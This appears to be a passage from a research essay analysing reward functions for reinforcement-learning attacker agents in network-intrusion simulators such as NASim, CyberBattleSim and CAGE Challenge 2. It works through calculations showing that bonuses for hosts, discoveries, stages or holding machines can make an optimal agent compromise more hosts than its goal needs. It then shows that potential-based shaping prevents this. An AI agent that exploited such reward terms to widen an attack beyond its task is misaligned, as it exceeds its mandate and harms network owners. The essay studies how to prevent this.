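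Simon and colleagues did not train agents without the bonus, so their results can't show its effect. Their three best methods finished the task in 15 to 20 steps on average, with returns of 140 to 180. They also looked at which types of action the agents used, and found that agents with similar returns behaved very differently. One had learned to try every exploit in turn without scanning, while the best scanned first and then chose. They describe an optimal policy as one that cuts out unnecessary actions, since every action lowers the return. This is right for a host the agent knows to be ordinary, because taking it over subtracts at least 6 from the return and adds 5.

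### Paying for a break-in with discoveries

The discovery bonus can encourage unnecessary break-ins, even though finding a host is not the same as attacking it, because an attacker can't see the whole network from outside. In StochNASim, the agent finds new hosts by running a subnet scan from a machine it already controls, and the scan requires root access on that machine. A subnet is a group of machines that can all communicate with one another. If the scan carries a penalty of 1 and finds n new hosts, the agent earns vn − 1, where v is the bonus for each discovery. If the agent can only run that scan by breaking into an off-path host, the discovery bonuses help offset the penalty for the break-in.

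Let F be the expected cost of getting the foothold and h the bonus for the host itself. With scans costing 1, the break-in is worthwhile when

h + vn > F + 1, or n > (F + 1 − h)/v

Here n counts only hosts that the attacker would not have discovered otherwise, because hosts it would find anyway on the way to the goal give it no extra reason to take the detour.

For the 2025 study, h is 5 and F is 6 if actions always succeed. The study's listed settings don't include v, so I assume the generator's default of 1. The break-even point is then two hosts, so the break-in is worthwhile if a scan finds three. With a success rate of 0.9, the break-even point rises to 2.67, and three hosts are still enough.

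In networks of 5 to 8 hosts, there are hardly ever three undiscovered hosts behind a machine that is off the attacker's path. NASim's generator puts one host in an outer subnet, one in a sensitive subnet and the rest in user subnets of up to five hosts each. With seven hosts or fewer, there are only three subnets, all connected to each other, and the attacker has to pass through the outer one anyway. An eighth host adds a second user subnet. At 1 per discovery, neither the host bonus nor the discovery bonus should therefore lead an optimal agent to break into an extra host it knows is ordinary, even though the reward is not potential-based.

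In larger networks, the discovery bonuses can make an unnecessary compromise worthwhile. The generator arranges the user subnets as a tree in which each can have two more below it, and it places one of the sensitive hosts in a subnet at the end of a branch. Suppose the attacker can reach a user subnet that is not on the path to that host and has two full subnets of five hosts each below it. With the generator's default rewards, an exploit, an escalation and a subnet scan cost 3 in total and earn 1 for the host and 10 for the discoveries, a net gain of 8. At γ = 0.99, the three-step delay reduces the discounted value of the two sensitive hosts, worth 20 in total, by at most about 0.6. Under the best policy, the attacker therefore breaks into that subnet, although the host bonus alone would not have justified it.

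The two bonuses widen an attack differently. If the host bonus exceeds the penalty for the actions needed to take over a machine, the attacker has a reason to take over every machine it can reach. A discovery bonus gives it a reason to take over one machine in each subnet that leads to undiscovered machines, but none in a subnet at the end of a branch, where there is nothing left to find.

The attacker needs only a scan to discover hosts from a machine it already controls. At the default settings, the scan is worthwhile whenever it finds two or more new hosts. The attacker then learns more about the network than it needs, but it doesn't break into any more machines to do so.

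### NASimJax and rewards scaled to the network

NASimJax has the same kind of reward with different values. Against the 50 for a sensitive host and 1 for each discovery, Simon and colleagues set costs of 1 for a scan and 3 for an exploit or an escalation. Their formula adds a host value after a successful escalation, and the only value they list is the one for sensitive hosts. An ordinary host therefore appears to earn nothing. (If every host earned 50, taking any off-path host would gain 44.)

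With no host bonus, only discovery bonuses can offset the cost of an exploit, an escalation and a subnet scan. These actions cost 7 in total, so the break-in is worthwhile only if the scan finds at least eight hosts that the attacker would otherwise miss. If user access is enough to run the scan, the cost is 4 and five hosts are enough. The largest networks in the study have 40 hosts across 16 subnets, an average of 2.5 per subnet, so one scan would usually have to reveal about three new subnets to find eight hosts.

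Discounting slightly increases the number of new hosts an attacker must discover for an off-path break-in to be worthwhile. Simon and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 for PPO, one of their learning algorithms. If the rest of the attack is worth 100, a three-step delay reduces that value by about 1.5, and the attacker needs nine new hosts instead of eight. Their description of the discovery reward as a mild incentive for exploration therefore looks fair for break-ins. The reward can still make a break-in worthwhile when an off-path subnet is well connected, and some networks will have such a subnet because their generator connects subnets at random.

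During training they also divide every reward by the number of sensitive hosts times the net value of one such host. Networks with more sensitive hosts produce larger returns, and this variation can make learning unstable. On any one network, dividing the whole reward by a constant does not change the best attack.

However, the constant varies between networks, and the agent isn't told which network it is on. It has to choose actions that do well on average over all the networks that fit what it has seen, and the division changes how much each network counts in that average. Suppose two kinds of network are equally likely and look the same so far. One has a single sensitive host, and breaking into a certain machine there would reveal ten new hosts. The other has four sensitive hosts, and the same break-in would reveal three. With an action cost of 7, the break-in gains 3 on the first network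 and loses 4 on the second, an average of −0.5. Dividing by roughly 50 and 200 gives 0.06 and −0.02, an average of +0.02. The division therefore makes breaking in the better choice, when previously the agent should not have done so.

With other numbers, the division could instead discourage a break-in. The change in weights would not affect potential-based shaping, because the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return on each network.

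### When the attack ends

NASim, StochNASim and NASimJax all end the episode when the attacker has taken the last sensitive host. As in the three-host network, this doesn't protect the other machines, because the agent can still compromise them first whenever doing so raises its return.

With discounting, the ending rule discourages detours somewhat, because any detour must come before the final reward and so delays it. If the episode continued after the last sensitive host was compromised, the attacker could compromise the extra machine afterward without delaying that reward.

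NASim also calculates an upper bound on the score for each network. According to the documentation, the bound assumes an attack that exploits one host in each subnet on the shortest route, plus the sensitive hosts, with each action subtracting 1 from the score. This narrow attack is the best one only if compromising extra hosts would not raise the score. If an ordinary host were worth 5 and could be compromised with one exploit that subtracted 1, each extra host would add 4 to the score.

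A step limit can protect off-path hosts if time is short, because steps spent on them are not available for the goal. The limits in these simulators are mostly too generous for that. The generator sets none by default. Simon and colleagues raised the limit to 5,000 steps in the 2025 study so as not to cut episodes off too early, while their better agents needed no more than about 20. A short limit can also work the other way, since an attacker that is running out of time may do better to collect bonuses than to try for the goal. This matters most for agents that seldom finish, such as the NASimJax agents on 40-host networks. (Since July 2022, NASim has reported reaching the goal and running out of steps as separate events, so training code can treat the two differently.)

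*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) removed the automatic ending, because a real attacker would not be told that it had found the last sensitive machine. It combines a modified version of NASim with a network of virtual machines on which the trained agent can run. The agent receives a small penalty for each step and a reward only for gaining privileged access to a sensitive host. There are no intermediate rewards, so the reward passes the test, but the attack continues until the agent chooses a special action to end it.

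In NASimEmu, an agent learns whether a host holds sensitive data only after gaining some access to it, so it may have good reason to break into hosts that turn out to be worthless. In one run on the virtual machines, the agent broke into a host in one subnet, found nothing sensitive, and then tried another subnet, where it recovered the data on its seventeenth tracked step. The first break-in was an unnecessary compromise only if the best strategy, given only what the agent knew, would have tried the other subnet first.

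The values from the 2025 study show how far such a search should go. Suppose that exploits always work and that user access reveals whether a host is sensitive. If the chance that it is sensitive is q, looking costs 3 and leads to a further gain of 97 with probability q. Under the base reward, the attacker should try the host if

97q > 3, or q > 3.1%

Now add the bonus of 5 for ordinary hosts. If the host turns out to be ordinary, the attacker can still escalate and recover 2 of the 3 it has spent. The condition becomes

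97q + 2(1 − q) > 3, or q > 1.1%

A bonus too small to justify taking a known ordinary host therefore still widens the search. Hosts with between a 1.1% and a 3.1% chance of being sensitive are worth attacking only with the bonus.

Janisch and colleagues cut every episode off at 20 steps instead of training an agent to decide when to stop. The task therefore became to take as many sensitive hosts as possible in that time. One of their scenarios contains no sensitive hosts, so the best behaviour there is to end the attack as soon as the agent recognises the scenario. Their agents could not do this, and the researchers left learning when to stop for future work.

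## CyberBattleSim: payments for ownership, and rewards tied to stages

In NASim, the rule for ending an episode shows fairly clearly what the attack is for. In CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released as open-source software in April 2021, the user sets the goal, so the same reward function can pass or fail the test depending on that choice.

CyberBattleSim begins after an intruder has taken one machine and models how the intruder spreads to others. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) lists three kinds of action for the attacker: a local attack on a node it owns, a remote attack on a node it has discovered, and a connection to another node. A node is usually a host, but it can also be a program or a user account. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacks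 yield credentials, which the attacker uses to connect to a new node and take it over.

### What the agent earns

Microsoft describes the reward as the value of a node, so that a database server is worth more than a test machine. The source code also rewards the steps that lead to a takeover. Braut (2024), in *Treniranje agenata za provođenje napada u simulatoru CCS korištenjem okruženja CyberBattleSim*, a master's thesis from the University of Zagreb, reproduces these constants:

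| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds for the first time | 7, minus the cost of the attack |
| The agent discovers a node | 5 |
| The agent discovers a credential | 3 |
| The agent discovers a property of a node, such as its operating system | 2 |
| Repeated attack, or invalid action | −1 |
| Suspicious behaviour | −5 |
| Wrong password, closed port or firewall block | −10 |
| Failed local attack | −20 |
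| Failed remote attack | −50 |

CyberBattleSim can also reward the agent for winning. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021) adapted the simulator to test decoys in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, and set this reward at 5,000. They also gave the agent 1,000 for each node it controlled and 50 for each successful exploit, and subtracted 1 for each exploit it used.

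The agent can collect each discovery reward only once, because the information has to be new. But it can earn the reward of 7 for a successful attack on the same node again if the simulation includes the built-in defender, which reimages (wipes and reinstalls) randomly chosen nodes. The same attack on a reimaged node counts as new. A potential would prevent this repeated gain by falling by 7 when the defender wipes the node.

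In CyberBattleSim, giving ordinary nodes a value of 0, as Schwartz did in the original NASim experiments, does not stop the attacker from earning rewards on them. Taking over a node allows the attacker to run local attacks on it, and the first success of each earns 7. If the attack has a cost of 1, a node with no value still yields 6. If the attack also reveals one new node and one credential, it yields 6 + 5 + 3 = 14.

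The penalties could discourage some detours, but the sources disagree about whether the agent receives them. Braut lists them as part of the reward. Walter and colleagues say that ToyCTF, an example network included with the simulator, had no negative rewards until they added some. Both could be right if the code changed between 2021 and 2024, or if the environment replaced negative rewards with zero before passing them to the agent.

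Whether the penalty applies matters mainly when an attack might fail. If a successful remote attack gains 6 and a failed one loses 50, trying it is worthwhile only if it works more than 50/56, or 89%, of the time. Without the penalty, any chance of success makes it worth trying, apart from the time lost. Discounting might then be the only reason for an agent to prefer the narrower attack, even under the base reward.

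### The same rewards under different goals

If the task is to own as much of the network as possible, then the node values belong to the base reward, and no takeover that adds to their total is unnecessary.

Braut's example sets a threshold instead: the attacker wins when it owns at least six nodes. The attack ends at the sixth node, so the node values can't lead the agent to take more than six, but they can change which six it takes. Suppose the attacker owns five and could take a test machine worth 1 in one action or a database server worth 50 in three. A reward given only for winning favours the test machine, because taking it wins sooner, but the node values can make the server the better choice.

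Walter and colleagues define two goals for the same network. For "Network Ownership", the attacker must hold a certain percentage of the real nodes. For "Key Terrain", it must exploit the most valuable one. Under the first goal, the reward of 1,000 for each node is base reward if the designer wants the attack to be as wide as possible. Under the second, it is intermediate reward and fails the terminal condition in the same way as the bonus on B in the three-host network.

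This failure has no effect on ToyCTF. Walter and colleagues worked out a successful path through its nine nodes and found that the attacker must own all of them to reach the most valuable one, at the end. Since there are no off-path nodes, an experiment on this network can't show whether a reward encourages unnecessary compromise.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Cyber Attack Strategy Using Reinforcement Learning*, extended ToyCTF by assigning values between 130 and 160 to nodes and costs between 1 and 2 to attacks. In the original, every attack cost 1. They argue that these values and costs help the agent avoid unnecessary actions. The costs might discourage useless attacks, but they are far too small to discourage a takeover.

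The node values are also a poor guide to which node is the target. The attack that Kim and colleagues describe ends with the theft of data from a virtual machine worth 140 points, but the website's directory, which the attacker reaches early, is worth 160. If the theft is the goal, the target accounts for only 140 of the 1,295 points available for node values.

The choice of goal also affects how researchers should measure success. Kunz and colleagues describe the goal in ToyCTF as owning critical nodes, but they compare attackers by total reward, which also rises with progress elsewhere. They train their defender on the negative of the attacker's reward, so if that reward includes bonuses for unimportant nodes, the defender will learn to protect those nodes as well.

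### One simulator with three goals

Continuous CyberBattleSim, a 2025 extension of Microsoft's simulator, makes the choice of goal explicit. Continuous CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* lists three:

| Goal | What the agent should do | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Control as many nodes as possible | It owns every controllable node it can reach, with root access |
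| Disruption | Disable as much of the network as possible | It has disrupted every node it can reach and stop |
| Discovery | See the whole network, then collect and copy out all its data | It has discovered every node it can reach, made it visible and copied out its data |

All three goals use the same general formula, a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties. The designer sets the weights. The bonuses include node ownership, node discovery, privilege escalation, data theft, denial of service and winning.

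When the goal is control, owning nodes is the task, so the ownership bonus is part of the base reward. Even if it were treated as an intermediate reward, it would be fairly harmless, because every completed attack ends with the same nodes owned and so, without discounting, earns the same total for ownership. Totals differ only between attacks that run out of time. The same is true of discovery bonuses when the goal is discovery.

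Under the discovery goal, the agent may be able to see a node and copy its data without taking full control of it. Continuous CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation* gives example settings for networks of 10 to 100 nodes in which the probability that a node requires privilege escalation ranges from 20% to 80%. Escalation is part of the task on nodes that require it, but on other nodes, a bonus for escalation or ownership gives the agent a reason to take control anyway if the bonus exceeds the reward deducted for the action.

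The same problem can arise with disruption if the agent can disable a node without owning it. A designer who switches from control to either of the other goals therefore has to change the weights too. The documentation gives some support for this, since denial of service is the only outcome it prioritizes for disruption.

Counting takeovers also doesn't measure the harm that comes from the disruption goal itself. An agent might compromise only a few hosts, all of them necessary for that goal, and still shut down the entire network.

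### How large a winning reward would have to be

With discounting, a large enough reward for winning can prevent detours, as in the three-host network. The numbers Walter and colleagues used show how large the reward may have to be.

Suppose the goal is Key Terrain, on a network that does have an off-path node. The attacker holds credentials for both the target and the off-path node and can take either in one action. Ignoring the small rewards and costs for exploits, taking the target earns 1,000 + R, where R is the reward for winning. Taking the other node first earns 1,000 now and 1,000 + R one step later. Going straight to the target is better if

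1,000 + R > 1,000 + γ(1,000 + R), or R > 1,000γ/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor | Winning reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 |
| 1 | No amount is enough |

A winning reward of 5,000 prevents the detour only if γ is below about 0.83. If the attacker needs nine unrewarded actions before it can take the target, the winning reward needed to prevent the detour rises to about 24,800 at γ = 0.9 and 108,500 at γ = 0.99.

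Lowering the discount factor doesn't protect reliably here either, even at an extreme setting. Walter and colleagues list γ = 0.015 for one of their learning algorithms. At that value, an agent that can take the target immediately will do so, because 6,000 is more than the 1,000 + 0.015 × 6,000 = 1,090 it would get by collecting a reward of 1,000 first and taking the target one step later.

But the agent may first need a successful exploit, worth 50 − 1 = 49, to get the target's credentials. Going straight for the target is then worth 49 + 0.015 × 6,000 = 139. Taking the off-path node first is worth 1,000 + 0.015 × 139, or about 1,002, so the agent does that even though the target is only two actions away.

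### Reward machines

Another approach is to reward the agent for completing stages of an attack. A reward machine represents the task as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states that each stand for one stage. Events such as finding a password move the attack from one stage to another, and the designer assigns a reward to each move.

Li, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, designed two of these machines for attackers in CyberBattleSim. The first has three working stages and an end state:

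1. Find new credentials.
2. Use them to connect to a new node. If the credentials run out, return to stage 1.
3. Raise the attacker's privileges on that node. If this achieves the overall goal, the attack ends with a reward of 10. Otherwise, the agent earns 1 and returns to stage 2 if it has unused credentials, or to stage 1 if it doesn't.

The second machine adds a stage at the beginning for discovering new nodes. It gives the same rewards of 1 and 10.

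Li and colleagues compared two ways of learning from each machine. One trains a separate neural network for each stage, and the other trains a single network for the whole attack. Each agent trained for 100 episodes of up to 1,500 actions, followed by 50 test episodes. The researchers used two of Microsoft's networks: ToyCTF and a chain of nodes with the target at the far end. These are the numbers of actions per episode:

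| Machine | Neural networks | Chain, training (mean) | Chain, testing (mean) | ToyCTF, testing (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One per stage | 186 | 23 | 206 |
| First | Single | 375 | 30 | 336 |
| Second | One per stage | 104 | 21 | 211 |
| Second | Single | 218 | 767 | 305 |

Separate networks did better in every comparison. The evidence that the second machine is better than the first is weaker. With separate networks on ToyCTF, the second machine had a lower mean number of actions in testing (295 against 329), but the first had a slightly lower median.

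The experiment doesn't show what effect the stage rewards had, because no agent trained without them. Both kinds of learner earned the same reward for the same behaviour, so the benefit of separate networks came from dividing up the learning. The chain also couldn't have revealed unnecessary takeovers, because the attacker has to raise its privileges on every node to reach the end. On ToyCTF, the researchers reported how many actions the agents took but not how many nodes they captured.

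### Every host, or once per stage

Li and colleagues describe the attack's goal in two ways. Their formal objective is to own as many nodes as possible, so the reward of 1 per node is part of the base reward. In their test networks, however, the goal is to capture the nodes marked as flags in as few actions as possible, which makes the reward for an ordinary node an intermediate reward.

Although it is tied to stages, this reward also credits the agent for every ordinary node it takes over. The machine returns to an earlier stage after each takeover, so the agent can earn another 1 from the next node. The reward includes no action costs, so only discounting discourages a detour. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.9.

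Suppose the attacker has a credential for an off-path node and can take full control of it in two actions, earning 1 on the second. The target is k actions away, with no other rewards before it, so the direct attack is worth W = 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. The detour is better if

0.9 + 0.81W > W, or W < 4.74

This happens when the target is nine or more actions away.

A designer could change the machine so that it rewards a stage only once. After the agent compromises its first ordinary host, the machine would move to a later stage and never return. In the three-host network, the agent would earn 5 for compromising A, which completes the stage, and nothing for then compromising B. The direct route through A would return 94 + 5 = 99, while the detour through B would return only 91 + 5 = 96.

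Tying rewards to stages is an improvement, because each stage's reward can make it worthwhile to take at most one extra host, however many the attacker can reach. But the reward is still not potential-based. A large enough stage reward can make the attacker take an ordinary host even if it could reach the target without taking any.

Discounting creates another problem, even if every route completes the stage. Suppose the agent earns 1 for its first ordinary host and 10 for the target, with γ = 0.9. Compromising the on-path host takes ten actions, and compromising the target takes another ten. Compromising an off-path host would complete the stage in two actions but delay everything else by two steps.

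- The direct route is worth 0.9⁹ + 10 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1.74.
- Taking the off-path host first is worth 0.9 + 10 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 1.99.

The best policy breaks into the off-path host to collect the stage reward sooner.

### A potential for each stage

Assigning a potential to each stage solves both problems. After each action, the agent receives γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) in addition to the base reward, where u and u′ are the stages before and after the action, which may be the same. The theorem still applies because the current stage is determined by the attack so far, so the network's state and the stage together can serve as the state in the proof. The potentials then cancel as before.

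For Li and colleagues' first machine, suppose the potentials are 0, 1 and 2 for the three working stages and 0 at the end. At γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Event | Original reward | Base reward plus shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a credential (stage 1 to 2) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Connects to a node (stage 2 to 3) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Raises privileges on an ordinary node, with credentials left (stage 3 to 2) | 1 | −1.1 |
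| Raises privileges on an ordinary node, with none left (stage 3 to 1) | 1 | −2 |
| Raises privileges on the target and finishes | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

An action that leaves the agent in stage 2 also subtracts 0.1, and one that leaves it in stage 3 subtracts 0.2.

Suppose an attacker in stage 2 takes an off-path node and then returns to stage 2. The detour adds 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19 in shaping. It also delays the shaping for the rest of the attack by two steps, which changes its value from −1 to −0.81. The shaping total is therefore −1, the same as without the detour. The attacker still loses overall because the detour delays the reward of 10.

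As with any other potential, the stage potential also has to fall to zero if the attack runs out of time.

The table also shows that this particular machine gives −1.1 even for taking an ordinary node that lies on the way to the target, because the machine returns to stage 2 and does not record how many nodes the attacker holds. The best policy stays the same, but the immediate reward discourages a step the agent needs to learn.

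A machine whose stages don't repeat avoids this. Suppose its potential is 0 at the start, 1 after the agent takes its first ordinary host, and 0 at the end. Taking that host earns 0.9 immediately. The agent then loses 0.1 on each later step except the last, when it loses 1. In the example with the quick off-path host, these shaping rewards sum to zero on either route after discounting. The direct route is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 1.35 and the detour 10 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 1.09, so the best policy doesn't take the off-path host.

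## CAGE Challenge 2: payments for holding hosts, and a staged alternative

In NASim and CyberBattleSim, attackers earn most of their rewards once, when they take a host or discover something. In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker earns a reward on every step while it controls a host, so its return depends on how early it takes each host as well as how many it takes.

### The network and the amounts

CAGE Challenge 2 was a public competition to build software that defends a factory's network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. The attacker starts with root access on one workstation, and the defender can't remove it from there. The attacker aims to reach the operational server, which the network needs to function, and disrupt its service. The challenge calls this disruption "impact". An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps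 and doesn't stop when the attacker succeeds, so an attacker that reaches the server early can disrupt it for longer.

The network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The shortest route to the target runs through one more workstation and two of the three enterprise servers, according to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, which includes a corrected version of the challenge software.

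| Hosts | Number | On the shortest route | Attacker's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | 5 | The starting one and one other | 0.1 each, except the starting one |
| Enterprise servers | 3 | 2 | 1 each |
| Defender's own machine | 1 | No | None |
| Operational hosts | 3 | No | 0.1 each |
| Operational server | 1 | Yes | 1, plus 10 for impact |

That leaves seven off-path hosts: three workstations, one enterprise server and the three operational hosts.

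The challenge states these amounts as penalties for the defender. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) gives the same figures, along with a penalty of 1 whenever the defender restores a host to a clean state. The attacker's reward mirrors the defender's penalties. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, who trained attackers on it, specify that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, apart from the 1 for restoring. (The original software didn't always follow these rules. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the reward.)

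The attacker's stated objective is impact, so the 10 per step is the base reward and the rewards for holding hosts are intermediate rewards. Potteiger and colleagues also measure the attacker's success by impact alone. The attacker's reward only partly mirrors the defender's, because the attacker gets no reward for forcing the defender to restore a host. This weakens the argument that the attacker's goal is to hurt the defender as much as possible, which would make every reward part of the goal.

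### What a held host is worth

An attacker that holds a host for n steps, at a payment of h per step, collects

h(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = h(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

or simply hn without discounting. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, an enterprise server is worth 63.4 and a workstation 6.3. Two attackers that finish with the same hosts can collect very different totals if one took them sooner, so the payments fail the third step of the test.

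A holding payment is easier to judge as an equivalent one-time bonus. Apart from a potential-based shaping term, a one-time bonus of b that the attacker gives back if it loses the host is the same as a payment of (1 − γ)b for each step it holds the host. If the attack has no time limit, a holding payment of h therefore favours the same policies as such a bonus of h/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that bonus is 10 for a workstation and 100 for a server, and the server's bonus equals the reward for ten steps of impact.

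Unlike the bonuses in CyberBattleSim, rewards for holding a host don't let the attacker gain by losing the host and retaking it, because losing the host stops the reward and retaking it merely restarts the reward.

### When an extra host repays the delay

The attacker loses no reward for acting, so the only drawback to taking an off-path host is the time it takes. Kiely and colleagues describe three actions for taking a host the attacker has already discovered: finding its services, exploiting one of them and escalating to root access. If these actions delay impact by three steps, the attacker loses 30 in reward. Without discounting, it must hold an enterprise server for 30 steps or a workstation for 300 to make up the loss.

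The delay also postpones the rewards for holding servers on the route. Suppose that nobody defends the network and every action succeeds. After eight steps (two subnet scans and two takeovers), the attacker holds a second workstation and an enterprise server. It could continue along the route, taking the next enterprise server at step 11 and the operational server at step 14, with impact from step 15, or it could take the off-path enterprise server first. That detour delays rewards of 1, 1 and 10 per step by three steps, which loses 36 in total, but it earns 1 per step from step 11 onwards.

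| Episode length | Earned from the extra server | Lost through delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 20 | 36 | −16 |
| 50 steps | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 100 steps | 90 | 36 | 54 |

The same reward function therefore favours the narrow attack in a 30-step episode and an unnecessary compromise in the longer ones. The six off-path hosts worth 0.1 are safe at all three lengths, because an attacker would earn less than 10 from holding any one of them in 100 steps.

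Longer episodes can change this even if the reward stays the same. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) used episodes of 200 to 500 steps on larger versions of the network. If the original network ran for 500 steps without discounting, taking a workstation at the start would earn about 50 and lose about 39 through delay, so the best policy would take it. At γ = 0.99, taking it would never be worthwhile, because even a workstation held forever is worth only 10.

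The sums also depend on how the software rewards impact, and the sources differ on this. In Kiely and colleagues' formula, the 10 applies when the attacker successfully executes the impact action, so an attacker that turns to another host gives up 10 on every step it spends there. In the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the reward continues until the defender restores the server, whether or not the attacker repeats the action. The attacker then loses nothing by taking over more hosts after the first impact, so the best policy is to go straight to the target and then take all seven off-path hosts. Those takeovers would make no difference to the attacker's total under the base reward alone, but the rewards for holding hosts give it a reason to make them.

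Such gaps are fairly common. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 10 left the reward function underspecified.

### Why a good defender makes extra hosts more attractive

An attacker that seldom reaches the target loses little by delaying. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) reports results for BLine, a scripted attacker that heads straight for the target, against defenders trained on the default penalties. In an average 100-step episode, BLine carried out 0.03 impacts. It had privileged access 21.8 times on enterprise servers, 8.1 times on the operational server and 4.2 times on workstations.

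If each instance of access earned one step's reward, BLine would have earned about 30 from holding hosts and 0.3 from impact, an average of about 0.3 per step. A three-step delay would therefore lose about 0.9. Holding an extra enterprise server would make up for that loss in one step, and holding an extra workstation would do so in about ten, compared with 30 and 300 steps when the attacker can disrupt the target at will.

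The defender's penalties may also lead it to leave workstations compromised for longer. Bates and colleagues point out that the penalty for restoring a workstation equals the penalty for leaving it compromised for ten steps, which biases defenders towards restoring servers.

However, an extra host can help an attacker that faces a defender. Two of the enterprise servers lead to the third. An attacker that holds both can still reach the third if the defender restores one, so the best policy under the base reward alone might be to take both.

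The rewards are also a poor guide for an attacker that is still learning. Bates and colleagues note that the operational server gives the same reward of 1 as an enterprise server, although it is much closer to the goal. Equal rewards also give the attacker no hint that the next server on the route is worth more than one off the route.

### A reward built from a behaviour tree

Potteiger and colleagues similarly object that the original reward gives the attacker little information about its progress. They replaced it with one based on a behaviour tree, which breaks a task into subtasks. On each step, the program works through the tree from the top, and each branch returns success, failure or still running. In a sequence of branches, the program moves on to the next only after the previous one succeeds. If a completed subtask comes undone, the program goes back to it.

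Behaviour-tree rewards started in robotics. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, used them for tasks such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The agent received a reward when a condition became true and a penalty when it turned false again. If the reward and penalty are equal, this is the change in a potential without discounting, so it lacks only the reset at the end. The researchers also used an automated solver to check the logic of each tree, including whether the agent could finish all the subtasks without undoing earlier ones. This check would not detect a reward for doing more than the task requires.

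The tree for network attacks has four parts:

1. Disrupt service on at least k of the network's nodes.
2. Move from the user subnet to an enterprise server.
3. Move from there to the operational server.
4. Keep impacting the operational server.

Each condition or action at the end of a branch has two rewards. The agent receives r₁ when the result changes, for example from running to success, and r₂ on every step that the result remains a success. r₂ rewards the agent for holding a stage of the attack, and the robotics version had no counterpart to it.

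### Attacker success under the two rewards

Potteiger and colleagues tested the rewards in the original challenge and in three variants, which gave the attacker an action that disrupts service on a node, an exploit that is harder to detect, or both. They set k to 3 in scenarios with the disruption action and to 0 otherwise.

The attackers trained against two fixed defenders: CardiffUni, which won the original competition, and KEEP, a newer agent designed to cope with different network layouts. Training lasted 500 rounds of 25 episodes, or 1.25 million steps. The researchers trained each attacker four times, kept the most successful version and tested it over 1,000 episodes. They measured success as the share of steps on which the attacker impacted the operational server.

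| Defender | Scenario | Original reward | Staged reward | Staged reward, attacker told its stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Disruption | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | Stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Disruption | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealth | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
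| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

With this amount of training, attackers given the staged reward reached the target more often in seven of the eight pairings and tied at zero in the other. Telling the attacker which stage it had reached made little difference to the final figures, so most of the improvement came from the reward itself. The figures are from the best of four runs, and a typical run may have done worse. The designers also supplied a good deal of knowledge, since the tree lays out the route from one subnet to the next.

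Retraining KEEP against the staged attackers then reduced the attackers' success to between 0 and 0.08, but the defender did slightly worse than before against the challenge's scripted attackers.

### Distraction or slow learning

The researchers didn't report how many hosts each attacker took, so their results can't show whether the attackers trained on the original reward compromised more hosts than necessary, or whether the rewards for holding hosts distracted them from the target.

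The defender's score can't replace that count. On the original network, the staged attacker never impacted the target under KEEP's defence, but KEEP still lost 42.1 points per episode, compared with 14.9 against BLine. Without any impact, all 42.1 points came from hosts the attacker held and hosts the defender restored, and the total doesn't show how much came from each.

The attackers may simply not have learned enough, and the amounts in the reward function show that this is at least a large part of the explanation. Consider the original network with CardiffUni defending. An attacker that held every host worth a payment from the first step to the last would earn

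4 × 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 4.7 per step

or 470 over 100 steps. Impact on 3% of steps would add 30, for a total of 500. No attacker with a success rate of 0.03 could earn more than that. The staged attacker impacted the server on 65% of steps, which the original reward values at 650 before any payment for hosts. The original-reward attacker had therefore missed a policy that was much better by the standard of its own reward. (With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is smaller but remains. The staged attacker would earn at least 371 for holding and impacting the server, and the other at most 328.)

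An optimal attacker under the original reward would thus have disrupted the target far more often than this one did. The rewards for holding hosts may still have contributed to the shortfall, because steady reward before the attacker finds the target can trap it in a mediocre policy. Training another attacker with rewards for impact alone would help separate that effect from a lack of guidance. Comparing how many off-path hosts each attacker held would show whether the holding rewards also widened the attack.

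### Testing the staged reward

The staged reward also needs the test. Its goal is lasting impact on the operational server, so the rewards in the tree's fourth part, including r₂ for keeping the impact going, make up the base reward. The rewards for the other three parts are intermediate.

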